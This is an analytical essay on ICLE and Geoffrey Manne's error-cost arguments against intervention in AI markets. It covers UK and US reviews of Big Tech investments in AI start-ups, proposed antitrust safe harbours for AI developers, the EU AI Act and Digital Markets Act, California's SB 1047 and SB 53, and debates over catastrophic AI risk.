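The CMA blocked none of these deals, as Manne and his co-authors had recommended for the three they discussed, but its reasons were less favourable to them. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) found that Microsoft had hired almost the entire team and had paid Inflection and its shareholders to give up any legal claims over the hiring. AI products go out of date quickly unless somebody keeps developing them, so the CMA saw the developers as the core of the business. It treated the hiring and the licence together as a merger, and added that hiring a team with the right know-how might count as one even without other assets.

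The CMA then let the deal stand because Pi was a weak competitor. It had few British users and had struggled to keep them, and other chatbots could easily copy its features. The CMA therefore rejected ICLE's view that merger law did not reach such hiring, but agreed that this deal was harmless. In this case, a regulator with a broad power to investigate did not produce a false positive, although the investigation took the companies' time and money.

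Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI is a harder case. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion by then and acknowledged that it had held material influence over OpenAI since its first investment in 2019. Officials had seen no reason to investigate then, because the industry was young and OpenAI sold nothing in Britain. By the time OpenAI became important, the legal deadline for investigating had passed. The CMA could now act only if Microsoft had since moved from material influence to control.

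Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) suspected that Microsoft had gained control of OpenAI in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, without warning Microsoft. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any employee who wanted to follow him. Four days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced that Altman would return and most of the board would leave. The CMA began looking into the partnership in December and took 15 months to decide that Microsoft had "a high level of material influence" over OpenAI but did not control it. The decision relied partly on changes the two companies made in January 2025 that reduced OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft's computers.

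Manne's advice to wait for evidence assumes that a regulator can still act when the evidence arrives. In this case the CMA could not, and a reasonable decision to do nothing in 2019 became permanent. That does not make the decision a false negative, because the CMA never decided whether the partnership harmed competition. The headline of TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft's $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* wrongly suggests approval. National Technology News' *UK competition regulator drops probe into Microsoft-OpenAI partnership* quotes the CMA's warning that its decision was not a finding "that no competition concerns arise". TechRadar also reports that critics suspected government pressure to favour economic growth, and ICLE had urged the CMA to keep growth in mind, but neither fact shows that growth decided the case.

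During the inquiry, OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither influence nor control over it. In September 2024, it described five critical inputs as potential levers for Microsoft and gave examples of how Microsoft had used them. The CMA removed the details from the published version. OpenAI wanted looser terms, so it had a motive to complain. Its change of position is still a reason to be cautious about treating a start-up's consent as proof that a deal serves it well, since a company may sign willingly when it is small and find the terms restrictive once it has grown.

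### Exclusive terms

Manne, Auer and Zuniga had also told the CMA that the start-ups made no competitively significant commitments in the three deals. As evidence, they said there were "no reports of exclusivity agreements" or of other terms limiting outsiders' access to the start-ups' models. But companies rarely publish such contracts, so a lack of reports is weak evidence of what they contain.

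The FTC could demand the documents, and in January 2025 its staff published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The staff found that the cloud companies had obtained various consultation, control and exclusivity rights, and that the developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investor's cloud services. The terms varied between partnerships. The report shows how much public accounts of such deals can leave out, but it does not refute ICLE on Mistral or Inflection, because Amazon's deal with Anthropic was the only one of ICLE's three that it covered.

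One of Amazon's terms was already public. Barnett (2026), in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, recounts that Anthropic agreed to make Amazon its "primary" cloud provider and to use Amazon's chips for future models. That term does not prevent anyone from using Anthropic's models, so it is consistent with what ICLE said about access. But it gives Amazon an advantage over other sellers of chips and cloud computing, the markets where entry is most expensive.

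Microsoft's terms with OpenAI went further. Microsoft was OpenAI's only supplier of computing power until January 2025. It also had an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's technology, although OpenAI kept the right to use and sell that technology itself. The CMA worried about foreclosure, which happens when a company cuts competitors off from something they need. If customers choose a cloud service partly for the models it offers, Microsoft could win them from other cloud companies by keeping OpenAI's models to itself. It could also withhold the models from companies that compete with its office software.

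### Barnett's defence

Jonathan Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, defends these partnerships in detail. He accepts that foreclosure can harm competition, as in Microsoft's campaign against the Netscape browser in the 1990s. But he says foreclosure requires exclusivity or something equivalent, and that Microsoft no longer has this over OpenAI. OpenAI has licensed its chatbot to Apple and buys computing power from Oracle, CoreWeave and Google. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up even its right to be offered new computing contracts first. OpenAI has also sold its products to businesses for less than Microsoft charges for similar ones.

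Barnett sees the partnerships as a division of labour in which the platform supplies money and data centres and the start-up supplies ideas. Venture capitalists might have refused to risk billions on a company with no proven way to make a profit, so OpenAI might never have become a serious competitor without Microsoft. He argues that critics must identify another way OpenAI could have entered the market about as quickly, because otherwise they are comparing a real market with an ideal one. A ban on partnerships could leave the platforms as the only companies able to build large models.

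This is a good argument against banning partnerships, but it is weaker against a regulator who wants to allow the investment and remove an exclusive term, because OpenAI might have got most of the money anyway. Nobody outside the negotiations knows how much Microsoft would have paid without exclusivity. Barnett would presumably answer that Microsoft was paying partly for the exclusive terms, which is probably true of the early deals, when OpenAI had little else to offer.

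Barnett also overstates how open the partnership had become. OpenAI was free to buy computing power from other companies, but the CMA noted that the January 2025 changes left Microsoft with exclusive rights over OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies build its models into their own software. The October 2025 agreement kept that exclusivity. A rival cloud company could therefore sell computing power to OpenAI and still be unable to offer OpenAI's best models to its own customers.

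Ganesh Sitaraman and Tejas Narechania, two law professors who favour stricter regulation, argued against the partnerships in an article that Manne and colleagues quote. They said that the companies with the computing power also dominate the development of models, and that Microsoft's stake, which they put at 49%, gave it "extraordinary influence" over OpenAI, as the fight over Altman had shown. Barnett replies that Microsoft has only a minority stake and no governance rights. The CMA's findings are closer to the critics' view on this point. It found that Microsoft had no right to appoint a director but still had a great deal of influence, because OpenAI needed computing power and worked closely with Microsoft.

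In a later article, Narechania and Sitaraman suggested that Microsoft might gain an unfair advantage by building OpenAI's technology into its own products. Barnett answers that better office software is good for customers, and that other platforms can do the same with other models. Amazon, for example, offers Anthropic's. This is his most persuasive reply, because the leading models are now close in quality and a cloud company that cannot sell one of them can sell another. It would be weaker if one developer moved far ahead.

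His statistics are less helpful. He reports that 13 large technology companies invested in 648 AI firms between July 2019 and December 2025, and he suggests that Microsoft was spreading its risk in an uncertain market. But the total includes some firms more than once, since Anthropic appears under Alphabet, Amazon and Salesforce. It also doesn't reflect the size of each investment. Microsoft put roughly 800 times as much into OpenAI as into Mistral, so the Mistral stake did little to spread its risk.

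The largest stakes have grown since ICLE wrote to the CMA. Amazon doubled its investment in Anthropic to $8 billion in November 2024. Court documents reported in March 2025 showed that Google owned 14% of the company, without voting rights. When OpenAI reorganised itself in October 2025, Microsoft's share came to about 27%. These are all minority stakes. Having two competing platforms as investors may even help Anthropic, since it can play one off against the other. But because both platforms profit from Anthropic's success, they have slightly less reason to compete hard with it and with each other.

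### Agreements between developers

Antitrust law is stricter about agreements between direct competitors. In December 2024 the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on such agreements without replacing them. When they asked for advice on new ones in 2026, ICLE proposed safe harbours, conditions under which the agencies would not normally challenge an agreement. The general safe harbour would cover companies with a combined share of no more than 20% of any market the agreement affects. For joint research the limit would be 25%. Companies that outgrew the limit would have two years to adjust. The general safe harbour would not cover mergers or agreements that are automatically illegal, such as price-fixing.

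The limit for research is higher because companies often cannot keep the benefits of their research to themselves. Suppose a project costs $10 million and would be worth $8 million to one company and $6 million to another. Neither would pay for it alone, but together they gain $14 million and can split the cost. It is still sensible to tie the safe harbour to market share, because two companies that would each have paid for research may do less of it together, and this risk is greater when they have few other competitors.

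Manne warns that legal uncertainty deters cooperation, and ICLE uses AI safety as an example. OpenAI and Anthropic carried out a joint safety evaluation in 2025, but only on models they had already released. ICLE cites an article in the online journal *Lawfare* that suggests antitrust worries may prevent tests on unreleased models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also begun to share information about "adversarial distillation", in which outsiders copy a model by collecting its answers, but they are unsure how much the law lets them share.

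However, ICLE's market-share limits would do little for these companies. If chatbots are a separate market, ChatGPT's share alone, about 61% in late 2025, would put any relevant project that included OpenAI far over both limits. The two-year allowance would not help, because it covers only companies that start below the limits. ICLE also proposes to protect the sharing of technical information about cyberattacks regardless of the companies' market shares, and warnings about distillation might qualify. Joint tests of unreleased models would qualify less easily, because they could reveal a competitor's plans.

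In 2026 AI companies also sought an antitrust exemption that would let them slow development together. ICLE's proposals do not mention it, and its support for joint safety tests does not show whether it would support a joint slowdown. An exemption changes the law, whereas a safe harbour only states how the agencies intend to use their resources. Congress created an exemption in 2015 for companies that share information about cyber threats, but sharing a warning does not reduce what a company sells. If the leading developers agreed to slow down, customers would wait longer for better models and might pay more for the existing ones.

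The companies that want the exemption also have a conflict of interest, since they could save billions on computing and protect their lead while claiming to act for the public. Courts usually ask for evidence in such cases. ICLE describes how American Airlines and JetBlue lost a case over their partnership after the court found that it had reduced flights and that the airlines had no reliable evidence for the benefits they claimed. AI companies would find it even harder to produce evidence, because they would be trying to prevent accidents that had not happened yet.

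The argument for an exemption is that a company that slows down alone loses customers to those that do not, even if all of them would prefer to be more careful. If the danger is real, banning an agreement to slow down is itself a false positive, and possibly a very harmful one. Rapid entry by new competitors limits the damage a cartel can do, but it would undermine an honest safety agreement just as fast. If the AI market is as open as Manne believes, a voluntary slowdown would probably not last long, and only a government could impose one that also bound newcomers.

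## The case against precautionary AI regulation in Europe and the United States

The error-cost argument extends from antitrust to precautionary regulation, meaning rules that restrict a technology, or require proof of its safety, before anyone has shown harm. A government rule has wider reach than a voluntary agreement, which makes it more effective but also spreads the damage if the rule is a mistake. A court that wrongly condemns one company's contract forbids that contract and discourages some similar ones, while a legislature that wrongly treats a technology as dangerous repeats the same false positive across a whole industry, and nobody sees the products that companies then decide not to build.

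Manne made the argument in a June 2023 filing to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on technology policy. He signed the filing with five ICLE colleagues, led by Kristian Stout, the centre's director of innovation policy. Much of ICLE's later work on AI rules is by Stout, Auer or Mikołaj Barczentewicz, or has no named author.

Stout, Albrecht and colleagues (2023), in *Response of the International Center for Law & Economics*, argued that "AI" covers chatbots, recommendation systems and much else, and that regulating all of these together would be a mistake, which they called "regulatory overaggregation". Easterbrook had argued in 1996 that a special law of cyberspace would be no more useful than a "law of the horse", and they thought the same of a law of AI. If cameras were new, they wrote, people could imagine many harms from them,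 but the law punishes secret filming and burglary without regulating cameras in general. They argued that existing law already covers a fraudster who uses ChatGPT or a property developer who uses AI to screen out buyers by race, and that new rules should wait for a new kind of harm that existing law misses.

They applied this to deepfakes, realistic fake images or recordings of real people. A victim in New York can already sue for defamation or emotional distress, and sometimes for false advertising or copyright infringement. But a lawsuit helps only if the victim can find the culprit, and people who make fake pornography often hide their identity.

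A broad rule can prevent the same harm across the whole industry or repeat the same mistake across it. Breadth therefore makes it worse to adopt a bad rule but also worse to forgo a good one, so it doesn't by itself favour restraint. Overaggregation is a stronger argument for restraint, because a single rule for very different products is likely to be wrong about some of them, however well it suits the rest.

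### Compliance costs and licences

Manne and his co-authors also argued that regulation protects large companies from small ones. They imagined a rule that costs each company $1 million a year. A company with 100 million users would pay one cent per user, while a newcomer with 100,000 users would pay $10. The large company may even profit, because it can raise its prices when its rivals have to raise theirs. They noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just asked Congress for a central AI regulator, though they did not claim he was trying to hurt competitors.

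How much this matters depends on how much compliance costs. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, cited the European Commission's estimate that complying with its planned AI law would cost roughly $193,000 to $330,000 at first and $71,400 a year after that. That would be a noticeable expense for a small company selling software to screen job applicants. For a company spending $100 million or more to train a model like GPT-4, the initial compliance cost would be at most a third of one percent of the training cost. Legislators can also exempt small companies, as California later did.

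Altman wanted the new regulator to license powerful AI systems. ICLE accepted that licences might suit a few uses, such as military weapons, but thought AI in general was more like chemicals, which different agencies regulate in different settings. Under licensing, a company might need permission before releasing a product, or even before correcting a fault in one. Wheeler, in *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* (Brookings), agreed that licences could entrench the leading companies but still wanted a specialised agency to set and enforce standards, so the case against licences does not by itself rule out a central regulator.

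ICLE scholars suggested that the government look into strict liability or product liability for AI. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes even if it was not careless. This demanding rule gives developers a reason to take precautions but lets them choose which ones. It works poorly when the damage is greater than the company could pay.

### The EU AI Act

The main law they were attacking is the European Union's AI Act. Kaminski and Selbst (2026), in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, explain that the Act is modelled on European product-safety law and sorts AI systems into tiers by risk. It bans a few uses, puts heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, such as selecting job applicants, and puts few or no duties on most others.

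Manne and his co-authors objected to the draft's definition of AI, which they said could cover spam filters and ordinary office software. *More Than Meets The AI* (Barczentewicz and Mueller, 2021) contains the same objection to an earlier draft. The Act's risk tiers answer part of this objection well, since a spam filter can count as AI and still have almost no duties. The final law also narrowed the definition to systems that infer how to produce their outputs, which excludes software that only follows rules written by people.

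They also criticised a proposal to make developers reassess a high-risk system if it learned something unexpected, arguing that unexpected discoveries are one of the main benefits of machine learning. Such discoveries are a benefit in a laboratory, but if a hiring tool finds an unexpected way to rank applicants, somebody should probably check it. They also asked why a law should ban facial recognition in public places when police might use it to find missing children or victims of trafficking. The final Act allows police to use it for both purposes, under conditions, which shows that lawmakers can correct a false positive before a rule takes effect, although they need critics to point it out.

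In *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Ebers supports regulating AI according to risk. He accepts that important parts of the Act do not do this, but argues that officials can fix the problem when they apply the law. ICLE's reaction to the European Parliament's vote was milder than the 2023 filing. In ICLE's statement (2024), Barczentewicz said it was hard to tell whether the Act would have much effect, because so much depended on rules that had not been written. He thought existing privacy and copyright laws were a greater obstacle for European developers because of "myopic enforcers". This complicates the view that governments should rely on existing law, which can also be broad, vague and badly enforced.

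The Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its bans took effect in February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, followed that August. The main duties for high-risk systems, the part of the Act that ICLE most disliked, were due to apply in August 2026. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister who wrote an influential report on Europe's economy, called for suspending them, according to Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these duties until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

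### The Digital Markets Act

Europe's Digital Markets Act (DMA) is an ex ante competition law. It lists "core platform services", such as search engines and app stores, and puts fixed duties on the largest companies that provide them, called gatekeepers. Regulators don't have to prove that a gatekeeper has harmed competition. When the Commission asked in 2025 whether to add AI to the list, ICLE opposed the addition, arguing that AI is too varied to count as one service and that fixed duties would discourage today's chatbot companies from trying new designs. It preferred ordinary competition law, applied case by case.

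The Commission can already use the Act against AI features in services on the list. *The DMA Compliance Trap*, by Năsulea and Năsulea (2026), who are critics of the Act, reports that in January 2026 the Commission opened two proceedings to specify how Google should open Android's AI features to rival services and share search data with competitors. The paper calls these the first DMA proceedings aimed directly at AI. ICLE objects to such duties because opening part of a phone's software to one outsider often means opening it to everyone, including attackers.

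Three months later the Commission finished its first review of the DMA and found it "fit for purpose". In ICLE's *Commission’s DMA Review ‘Marks Its Own Homework’, Ignores Costs to Europeans* (2026), Auer complained that the Commission had graded its own work and ignored the harm from late product launches. Google's Gemini and its AI search summaries, for instance, reached Europe months late. Such delays do harm Europeans, but the DMA may not have caused all of them. Google had already postponed Bard's European launch in 2023 after questions from Ireland's privacy regulator, before gatekeepers had any duties under the DMA. The Open Markets Institute had the opposite complaint, that the review missed a chance to deal with AI and cloud computing.

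The argument about compliance costs does not apply to the DMA, because its duties fall only on the largest companies and are meant to help their rivals. ICLE's *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries* raises the better objection that the Act describes the markets of the 2010s. An independent AI assistant could become the main way people shop and search without fitting any of its categories. But the paper also plays down the danger that Google will favour its own AI, partly because the Commission is already using the DMA to open Android. If that is right, the Act is already helping to limit this danger.

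### California's two bills

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass casualties. Manne's 2023 filing came before the bill, but others made a similar case against it. ECIPE (2024), a free-trade think tank in Brussels, called it a precautionary measure against "extreme" risks. Opponents also said it should have regulated harmful uses instead of the technology.

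Supporters answered that the bill required little. A California Assembly committee called its requirements "not onerous" and pointed to the $100 million threshold. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) accused opponents of exaggerating how many developers the bill covered and how sure those developers had to be that a model was safe. Late amendments weakened the bill further. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Why California’s AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, lamented that it no longer created a new agency or let the state sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. The amended bill relied heavily on liability, an approach close to what Manne and his co-authors had suggested exploring a year earlier.

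Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it did not cover smaller models that might be just as dangerous or account for where companies used the large ones. But he also said California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, so he was not endorsing ICLE's approach.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. The strictest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes a partly similar approach, in which frontier rules cover large developers rather than particular models or uses.

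SB 53 is hard to oppose on error-cost grounds, because it doesn't require anyone to prove that a model is safe. If the law turns out to be unnecessary, a few rich companies will have written some reports. Suppose society loses 1 unit from an unnecessary law and 20 from missing a real danger. Under the earlier decision rule, the state should act if the probability of danger is above about 5%.

### Federal rules and the FTC

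ICLE prefers a single federal AI policy to fifty state ones. In January 2025 President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI, and in February the government asked for public advice on an "AI Action Plan". Stout, writing alone for ICLE in March, recommended federal rules that would preempt, or override, contradictory state laws. He wanted regulators to focus on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do without it, and to save the closest scrutiny for areas such as health care, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

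*Response of the International Center for Law & Economics* (Stout, 2023) called for rules that were "harm-based, rather than risk-based". By 2025 Manne had softened his position. He still preferred to respond to observed harms, but accepted that a proportionate risk-based framework could also work, which is close to Ebers's view of what the AI Act should be.

Manne and Harper (2024), in *A Choice-of-Law Alternative to Federal Preemption of State Privacy Law*, proposed dealing with conflicting state privacy laws by letting companies and customers choose by contract which state's law to follow. This would keep competition between states, but it suits privacy better than AI safety, because a person hurt by a stranger's use of AI never signed a contract with the developer.

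In December 2025 Trump ordered the FTC, in Executive Order 14365, to explain when its power over deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make AI companies alter truthful answers. The FTC, by then under Republican control, proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in July 2026. ICLE welcomed the proposal's call for a national framework and its criticism of heavy state regulation, but asked the FTC to revise it substantially.

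ICLE raised a free-speech objection, arguing that AI companies make editorial choices when they train their models, so the First Amendment protects a chatbot's answers much as it protects search results. In its view, the FTC can punish a false advertisement for a chatbot but should not judge whether the chatbot's answers are politically slanted. ICLE also doubted that users could claim to have been deceived, because companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google warn them that answers may be wrong. It expected unreliable chatbots to fare badly against competitors, and noted that Google quickly revised its chatbot after public criticism of its false outputs.

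ICLE also objected that the FTC Act probably does not override state AI laws. State consumer-protection laws have long operated alongside the Act, and ICLE knew of no state AI law that made it impossible to obey the Act as well. ICLE does agree with the FTC that conflicting state laws are a problem.

The comments show that ICLE also opposes intervention by a Republican-led agency. They do less to answer the suspicion that ICLE argues for its funders, since the free-speech argument would protect AI companies from the FTC. The preemption argument is better evidence against that suspicion, because it would leave those companies subject to state laws that many of them want to escape.

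The free-speech argument also weakens the case for relying on existing law. ICLE quotes a court's view that the First Amendment may protect search results from "most, if not all, kinds of civil liability". If chatbot answers had the same protection, people harmed by them would find it hard to sue, and the product liability that Manne and his co-authors suggested in 2023 would cover much less. ICLE accepts exceptions for fraud, defamation and speech that is part of a crime, but many careless and dangerous answers fall outside those exceptions.

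### Harm that cannot be undone

All these arguments for waiting assume that somebody can correct a false negative later. A new competitor can end a monopoly and a court can compensate a fraud victim, but neither can reverse an engineered pandemic.

In 2023 Manne and his co-authors argued that the fear of a superintelligent AI killing everyone was not "a legitimate basis for new regulatory frameworks", since the systems of the time were "essentially just advanced prediction engines". They conceded that they might have to revisit this as the technology progressed. By May 2026, in an article on Truth on the Market, Stout was treating it as obvious that AI is risky and accepting that threats from cyberattacks and biological weapons are "hard to dismiss".

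Under the decision rule, a huge potential loss can justify a ban even when the probability of disaster is small, but only if the ban reduces the risk. Suppose the loss from a mistaken ban is still 60 units, as in the first example, and the loss from a disaster is 10,000. The threshold falls to 0.6% if the ban would certainly prevent the disaster. It is about 6% if the ban would remove only a tenth of the danger, and about 38% if it would remove a hundredth.

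Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), criticize the demand for evidence before regulation. AI companies control much of the evidence about their own systems, and the easiest harms to document are those that have already happened. Tobacco companies spent decades calling for more research while people died. Casper and his co-authors therefore want governments to start with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to report incidents and give outside researchers access. SB 53 does some of this, as does the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes this duty as particularly valuable.

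Noam Kolt, a law professor, is more worried about rare events with enormous consequences. In *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024) he argues that market forces will probably not prevent them, because an AI company does not bear the cost of harm spread across society. Liability does not solve this problem either, because a company cannot pay damages greater than its assets, so the threat of larger damages gives it no extra reason to be careful. Kolt also criticises the AI Act for concentrating on immediate risks.

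Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, who work on law and AI, argue that a government unsure how dangerous AI will become should keep its options open by hiring experts, gathering information and preparing emergency powers, without yet banning anything. This is the hardest proposal for Manne to reject, because they share his concern about acting too soon and because preparation makes later correction possible, which his own argument depends on. He could reasonably worry that an agency created to prepare for regulation would soon find reasons to regulate.

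ICLE's best evidence that precaution can cause deaths comes from nuclear power. The 2023 filing cites a study of Japan, which shut down its reactors after the Fukushima accident. People used less energy, and more of them died as a result. Precaution clearly can cause irreversible harm, and in AI it could do so by slowing medical research. But Japan acted after a disaster, so the case also illustrates the risk that a government that waits for harm will be frightened into overreacting.

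Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, gives ICLE's most developed answer. He concludes that the risk usually comes from particular capabilities and the people who can use them, not from the existence of a model. He suggests that providers watch for suspicious use and perhaps check the identity of customers who want the most sensitive capabilities, as banks do. He is sceptical of a proposal for licensed private inspectors to certify whole AI systems, because companies would pay their own inspectors, as borrowers pay credit-rating agencies. He also wants defensive AI to spread widely, since the same skills that help an attacker find a flaw in software help its owner repair it.

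This reply is serious because a narrow control does less harm than general supervision if it proves mistaken, and it may reduce the danger more. It is also an ex ante rule, so Stout no longer relies only on responding to harm after it happens. Defence is less promising in biology, where a vaccine takes much longer to make and distribute than a software update.

Access controls also require someone to find out what a model can do before its public release, which brings back some of the testing that Stout is wary of. They mainly guard against misuse and would do less about a system that caused harm without a malicious user. They cannot protect an open model once people have downloaded it, because it runs on their own computers, where no provider is monitoring it. In his filings, Manne counts on such models to keep the market competitive.
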